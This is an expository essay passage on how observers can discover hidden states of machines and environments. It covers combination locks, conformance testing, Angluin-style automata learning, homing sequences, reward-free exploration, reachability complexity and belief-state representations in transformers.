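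The systems nevertheless differ in their potential. The alternative's middle state behaves like a 95% chance of being in the original's middle state and a 5% chance of being in its right state. If an engineer could put each system in its middle state, one float would return the original to its left state 50% of the time and the alternative 47.5% of the time. An observer limited to the three actions can't run this test. After a reset, no sequence of actions and observations can make them more than 95% sure that the original is in its middle state, so they can't reach the belief that would reveal the difference.

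For many purposes this ambiguity is harmless. In simulations of the tiger problem, a maze and a version of the three-action system, planners using the learned models earned about as much reward as planners using the true ones. Expectation-maximisation, a common alternative, consistently converged to models that predicted the observations correctly but had the wrong transitions and observation probabilities.

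The hidden states matter more when someone wants to give the system a new goal. Shaw and colleagues simulated a noisy hallway and asked a planner to stay in the middle, where the observations are ambiguous. When they rewarded the observations typical of the middle, the planner wasted time on resets, because being completely lost produced the same mixture of observations. It behaved correctly, once it had enough data, when they rewarded the middle state itself. They could reward that state because the method recovers all the states of that hallway separately. If the middle had shared its observations with another state, they could have rewarded only the group containing both.

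## What it costs to find a hidden state

Shaw and colleagues' learner could study every hidden state of its hallway because random actions kept leading back to each one. Other systems have states that random actions almost never reach. An observer's chance of finding such a state depends on whether they can choose the inputs, reset the system, put an upper limit on how many states it might have, or look inside it.

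### Combination locks

The five-state machine, started in state 0, waits for one of the eight possible sequences of three inputs. We can build a similar machine for any sequence of n inputs. It needs n + 1 states to track how much of the sequence the latest inputs match. It outputs 0 until the sequence is complete and 1 forever after. With k possible inputs, there are kⁿ sequences of length n. If k is 2 and n is 20, a machine with 21 states could be waiting for any of 1,048,576 sequences. Moore described machines of this kind in 1956, and computer scientists call them combination locks.

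An observer who can't choose the inputs has to wait for the right sequence, which may never come. Even an observer who can choose them rules out only one candidate sequence with each wrong guess. Suppose this observer thinks a system is equally likely to be a lock with an unknown combination of twenty binary inputs or a machine that always outputs 0. After 10,000 different wrong guesses, the probability that it is a lock is still 49.8%. After half of all possible combinations have failed, it is one third.

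The guesses can overlap. The ten inputs aaababbbaa contain all eight sequences of length three, and a well-chosen run of 1,048,595 inputs contains every sequence of length twenty. A stricter lock checks only the first twenty inputs after a reset and, if they are wrong, outputs 0 until the next reset. Guesses can then no longer overlap, so each needs its own reset, and trying them all takes about 21 million inputs.

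No cleverer strategy helps much, because every wrong guess produces the same zeros and so gives no hint about the right one. Dana Angluin used this fact in 1981 to prove that every method of learning a machine exactly from experiments alone takes exponential time on some combination lock, even with resets, as Ron and Rubinfeld (1997) recount in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*. Yannakakis (2006) uses a combination lock to explain why identifying a machine is hard even if the tester knows that it is communicating and how many states it has.

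An observer who only watches also faces a computational problem. Rivest and Schapire (1994), in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, cite proofs that it is NP-complete to find a machine that fits a given record and has at most a given number of states. They conclude that active experiments are indispensable.

### Tests with a bound on the number of states

Engineers meet the same difficulty when they check whether a device matches its specification. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a way to settle the question for any device that has at most e more states than the specification. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, explain that each test joins three pieces:

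- a sequence that leads to one of the specification's states
- up to e + 1 arbitrary inputs
- a sequence that helps to distinguish the specification's states

Take the four states that the five-state machine can reach from state 0 as the specification. The empty sequence, a, ab and aba lead to them, and the current output, the output after a and the output after ba distinguish them. If e is 0, we can drop every test that forms the beginning of a longer one, and ten runs remain:

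aaa, aaba, abaaa, abaaba, ababa, ababba, abba, abbba, ba, bba.

These runs contain 43 inputs, and any machine with at most four states that passes all of them behaves like the specification forever. For example, if a fault sent the b-arrow of state 2 to state 1 instead of state 0, the run abbba would end with a 1 instead of a 0.

To see why the method works, suppose a device passes the tests. The four opening sequences must lead to four different states, because the distinguishing sequences gave different outputs after each. At most e states remain. If any of them is reachable, at least one is a single input away from the states already found. Once we add that state, the same is true of those that remain. So e arbitrary inputs after the opening sequences are enough to reach every reachable state. With one more input we can follow every arrow from these states, and the distinguishing sequences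 show where each one leads.

The price is that each extra state doubles the number of runs, to 10·2ᵉ:

| Extra states allowed | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 320 |
| 10 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 10,485,760 |
| 29 | 5,368,709,120 |

The last row is for an observer who wants to rule out every machine as large as the 33-state one we built to illustrate Moore's second theorem. The tests for three extra states expose that machine, because one of their 80 runs has eight inputs and lacks aba, but they would miss other machines of the same size. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) calls the arbitrary inputs in the middle unavoidable, and these inputs make the amount of testing grow exponentially.

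A small value of e is also hard to justify. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states. They therefore limit how far away the extra states are instead of how many there are, assuming that every state of the device lies within e inputs of the states that the opening sequences reach. They prove that the Vasilevskii-Chow tests and several later versions remain complete under this assumption, which allows for much larger machines. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, tests with e = 2 cover devices with up to 9,309 states, while the old guarantee covered at most 57.

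This works well for faults that a programmer introduces near a device's normal operation. It doesn't help with a combination lock, whose last state is twenty inputs from the start. If the specification is a machine that always outputs 0, the observer would have to set e to 20.

Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, use fewer tests by assuming that some inputs rarely matter. Their example is a coffee machine with buttons for coffee, espresso and tea and a slot for one-euro coins. In an early model of the machine, the tea and espresso buttons do nothing, and leaving them out of the middle of each test cuts the number of tests from 112 to 12. The 12 still reveal that the model loses track of the second euro when someone inserts two and then orders two coffees. But they would miss a machine that gave free coffee after three orders of tea in a row,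 which the full set would catch. Since the tester can't check the assumption from outside, Kruger and colleagues combine several reduced sets and favour those that have found mistakes before. This let them learn models of large industrial systems that earlier methods couldn't handle.

*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) deals with systems that never recover from an error, such as a network connection that has closed. A test can stop at the first error, and a tester who knows in advance which inputs cause errors can skip those tests. In a toy model of a security protocol, this leaves one test out of seven. On realistic benchmarks, such knowledge reduced the number of interactions by at least an order of magnitude. Kocsis and colleagues extended the Vasilevskii-Chow method to automata that can follow several paths at once or attach numerical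 weights to them. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) covers machines with rules over large sets of inputs, but its guarantee still requires an upper bound on the number of states.

### A teacher who knows the answer

Unlike a tester, who starts with a specification, a learner has to build one. The standard method is Angluin's 1987 algorithm. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) distinguishes several kinds of question that a learner can put to a teacher, and the 1987 algorithm uses two of them. In a membership query, the learner asks for the output after a particular input sequence, which it can find by resetting the machine and trying the sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, an input sequence on which the model is wrong.

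When the algorithm runs on the five-state machine, started in state 0, the learner first tries the empty sequence, a and b. It sees only zeros, so it proposes a machine with one state. The teacher replies that this model is wrong about aba. The learner then records the outputs after every prefix of this counterexample (the empty sequence, a, ab and aba) and after each prefix followed by one more input.

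So far, the first three sequences all have output 0 and look like the same state. Adding an a to ab gives 1, but adding it to the other two gives 0, so the learner makes "output after a" a standard test. The empty sequence and a still look alike until the learner adds a b to each. This gives b and ab, which the new test distinguishes, so "output after ba" becomes a standard test too. All four sequences now have different results. The learner reads off the arrows and proposes the correct four-state machine, which the teacher confirms.

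The hardest step is finding aba, and the teacher did that for the learner. With a combination lock of length twenty, the first counterexample has to contain the combination. If the teacher gives the shortest counterexample, the learner can work out the whole 21-state machine from the outputs of fewer than 900 sequences. Without the teacher, the learner might have to try a million sequences before it sees an output of 1.

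Learners can't get exact answers to equivalence queries about a machine they can only test from outside, so they approximate the answers. They can check the proposed model with the Vasilevskii-Chow tests, which again requires assuming a bound on the number of extra states. Kruger and colleagues report that such tests account for most of a learner's interactions with the system. Learners can also try random sequences, which gives a statistical guarantee. If a model is right about 1,000 random sequences of twenty inputs, the learner can be 95% confident that the model is wrong about fewer than 0.3% of such sequences. For a lock of length twenty, a model that always outputs 0 is well below that limit, because it is wrong about only one sequence in 1,048,576.

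### Learning without a reset

Angluin's learner starts each sequence it tries from the same state, which is difficult with many systems. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* notes that each reset may need human intervention, and that splitting one long test into many short ones can hide faults that involve extra states. For instance, the nine-state machine whose output changes at the eighth input would look like a machine that always outputs 0, however many seven-input runs were tried.

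*Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) replaces resets with homing sequences, which are series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended in. For example, if we remove state 4 from the five-state machine and send the b-arrow of state 3 to state 0, the machine becomes communicating, and the single input a is a homing sequence. It leads from states 0 and 1 to state 1, where the output is 0, and from states 2 and 3 to state 3, where the output is 1.

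A learner can use this without knowing the table. Whenever a produces a 0, the machine is in the same state as the last time a produced a 0. So the learner can send a before each test and keep separate notes for tests that follow a 0 and tests that follow a 1. In effect, it runs one copy of Angluin's algorithm for each output.

At first, the learner doesn't know a homing sequence either. It starts with a guess and watches for contradictions. If the guess produces the same outputs on two occasions but the same test then gives different results, the machine must have been in two different states. The learner adds that test to the guess and starts again. *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (2026) notes that a homing sequence always exists if every pair of states can be distinguished, but deciding whether there is one within a given length is NP-hard.

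Rivest and Schapire proved that their algorithm very probably finds the correct machine in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. The algorithm still needs a teacher to supply the counterexamples. Ron and Rubinfeld replaced the teacher with random exploration for machines with a small cover time. The cover time is the number of random inputs that gives at least a 50% chance of visiting every state, whichever state the machine starts in. The learner has to be given an upper limit on the cover time. It can't efficiently estimate this limit from experiments, because a combination lock, whose cover time is exponential, looks just like a one-state machine, whose cover time is 1.

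Rivest and Schapire observe that without a reset, a learner eventually gets trapped in one part of a non-communicating machine, as it would in state 3 of the original five-state machine. Resets to state 0 would let it study the other three reachable states, but never state 4.

A learner doesn't always have to visit every state. In their 1994 paper, Rivest and Schapire describe a program that worked out the structure of a Rubik's Cube, which has about 10¹⁹ states, in about two minutes on a computer of the time. It visited only about one state in 10¹⁴. The program relied on many tests being equivalent, meaning that they give the same result from every state. For example, suppose a robot sees the leftmost bit of a ten-bit register and can flip that bit or rotate the register. The register has 1,024 states, but the robot has only 20 different tests to learn, because every test reads one of the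 ten bits or its opposite.

This saving disappears if the machine behaves differently in one particular state. Suppose a light comes on only when the register holds one particular pattern. Each of the 1,024 patterns the register might hold now requires a different set of flips to turn the light on, which adds 1,024 tests, no two of them equivalent. A robot that had learned only the first 20 tests could predict every bit perfectly without knowing anything about the light.

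### States that hardly affect the reward

An agent can still earn a high reward if it ignores states that no policy is likely to reach. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this precise for agents that can see the state of their environment. It calls a state δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability greater than δ. The agent first explores all significant states without knowing the rewards. It can then compute a good policy for any given reward function without further exploration.

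A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose the total reward in a run lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's model is wrong only about a state that every policy has at most a 0.1% chance of visiting. Its estimate of any policy's expected reward is then off by at most 0.001, so the policy that looks best to the agent is within 0.002 of the true best. Errors from many such states could add up, so the threshold δ must be small enough that even their combined effect doesn't matter. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) uses the same division and rewards its exploring agent for trying actions in states it has rarely visited.

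Combination locks still matter, because a policy that enters the right combination reaches the lock's last state with certainty, which makes that state as significant as any other. An agent that sees the lock's state can find the combination quickly, because it can tell whether each input brings it a step closer. If one input doesn't, the agent re-enters the correct inputs it has already found and tries the other. For a combination of twenty inputs, this takes at most 230 inputs, so the million guesses are necessary only when the state is hidden.

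In a POMDP, then, some further assumption has to make up for the hidden state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, assume that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations. If b and b′ are two beliefs, and Ob and Ob′ are the probabilities they imply for the next observation, then

‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖

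for some γ above zero, where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute differences. For an agent in the tiger problem that only listens, γ is 0.7, because the two positions of the tiger produce each sound with probabilities that differ by 0.85 − 0.15.

Their algorithm looks for a small set of policies whose observations can be combined, with limited weights, to match those of any other policy. Because different states produce different observations, these policies together visit every reachable hidden state, although the agent never knows which state it is visiting. The computation needed grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. But the assumption excludes combination locks, because all but one of a lock's states output 0, which makes γ zero. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), by the same researchers, notes that the assumption requires at least as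 many observations as states, which rules out any machine with two outputs and more than two states.

All these guarantees assume the usual starting state and dynamics. Exploring without a reward protects the agent against a change of goal, but not against a change in how its environment works. In the five-state machine, no policy can reach state 4 from state 0, so state 4 is insignificant at any threshold when the machine starts in state 0. After the faulty repair that sends the b-arrow of state 2 to state 4, the inputs abb lead there every time. Changing the starting state matters as much. If the agent starts half the time in the state it used to have a 0.1% chance of visiting, its estimates can be off by 0.5 instead of 0.001.

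How much a state matters can depend on the length of a run. In an example from *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent reaches one state after H steps and another after H + 1 steps, each with probability 1/2. If runs last H steps, the second state is insignificant, but with one more step it becomes as important as the first. The size of the rewards can also affect how much a state matters. A 0.1% chance of losing 1 is negligible next to a total reward of 1, but a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 is not.

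### When the mechanism is known

An observer who has a machine's table can find the reachable set without experimenting, by following arrows as we did for the five-state machine. A machine with a million states and two inputs has two million arrows, which a laptop can follow in about a second. A combination lock is as easy as any other machine, since the observer can read the combination off the arrows that lead to the last state.

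But few real systems come with such a table. A circuit or program is usually described more compactly, by rules for updating each bit of its memory, and its state is the contents of that memory. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, too many to list in a table. For compact descriptions, deciding whether a state is reachable is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve the problem using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the description, but the problem is as hard as any that can be solved within such a limit. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

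Someone can know a mechanism completely and still not know how to reach one of its states. A carefully written login program, for example, stores only a scrambled version of the password, computed by a function that is easy to apply but hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the program scrambles it the same way and checks whether the results match. An engineer can read every line of the program and know exactly what happens after a successful login, but may have to guess passwords to log in.

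If a program can use unlimited memory, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will reach a given state. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program would reach its final state and stop. We could then write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code, runs forever if the answer is that it stops, and stops otherwise. The algorithm would be wrong about that program. Alan Turing proved a result of this kind in 1936. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a search would always finish, but it could take longer than anyone can wait. Engineers can still settle many particular cases without a search. For example, if a program never changes a certain bit, it can't reach any state in which that bit has a different value.

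### Internal readings along a history

An observer can read a system's internal states without knowing its whole mechanism. Suppose an observer sees the state of the five-state machine throughout the run on abbaabb. The readings are 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, which reveal four of the machine's ten arrows. They don't include the arrow from state 2 to state 3, because the machine never received an a in state 2. The observer can see from the readings that this input is worth trying, and one who controls the inputs can find state 3 with the next few. An observer who can only watch learns more about the states that occurred, but nothing about state 3.

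In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the networks behind most language models, to predict the output of random processes with a few hidden states. For each sequence of outputs, they used Bayes' rule to calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state. They could recover these beliefs with a linear formula from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a sequence. For one process with three hidden states, the reachable beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in the activations. The activations also distinguished some beliefs that imply the same prediction for the next output but different predictions for later ones.

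The linear formula works like an interpretation map that researchers estimate from sequences the process produces. If the process never produces aba, Bayes' rule gives no belief after aba, so there is no target for fitting the formula there. Two networks could have the same activations on every sequence without aba, and so the same beliefs by this method, but respond to aba completely differently.

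Researchers who have the network can run a new experiment by feeding it aba and observing the result. But as with a combination lock, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token inputs.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski et al., 2025) later explained how a transformer's attention layers compute such beliefs. Attention combines the evidence from all earlier outputs in parallel instead of updating one step at a time, so it can carry out only part of the exact Bayesian calculation. This kind of explanation is more informative than a fitted formula because the network applies the same weights to every input, including untested ones.

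In *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), Shai and colleagues found that when a process is made up of several independent parts, transformers tend to keep a separate belief about each part, in different directions of the activations. For ten parts with two hidden states each, that takes 10 numbers instead of the 1,023 needed for a joint belief. A researcher who knows how each part behaves could then predict combinations that have never occurred, much as Rivest and Schapire's program could predict positions of the cube that it had never visited. But the prediction depends on the parts being independent, and if a network reacted differently to one particular combination, histories without that combination might not reveal it.
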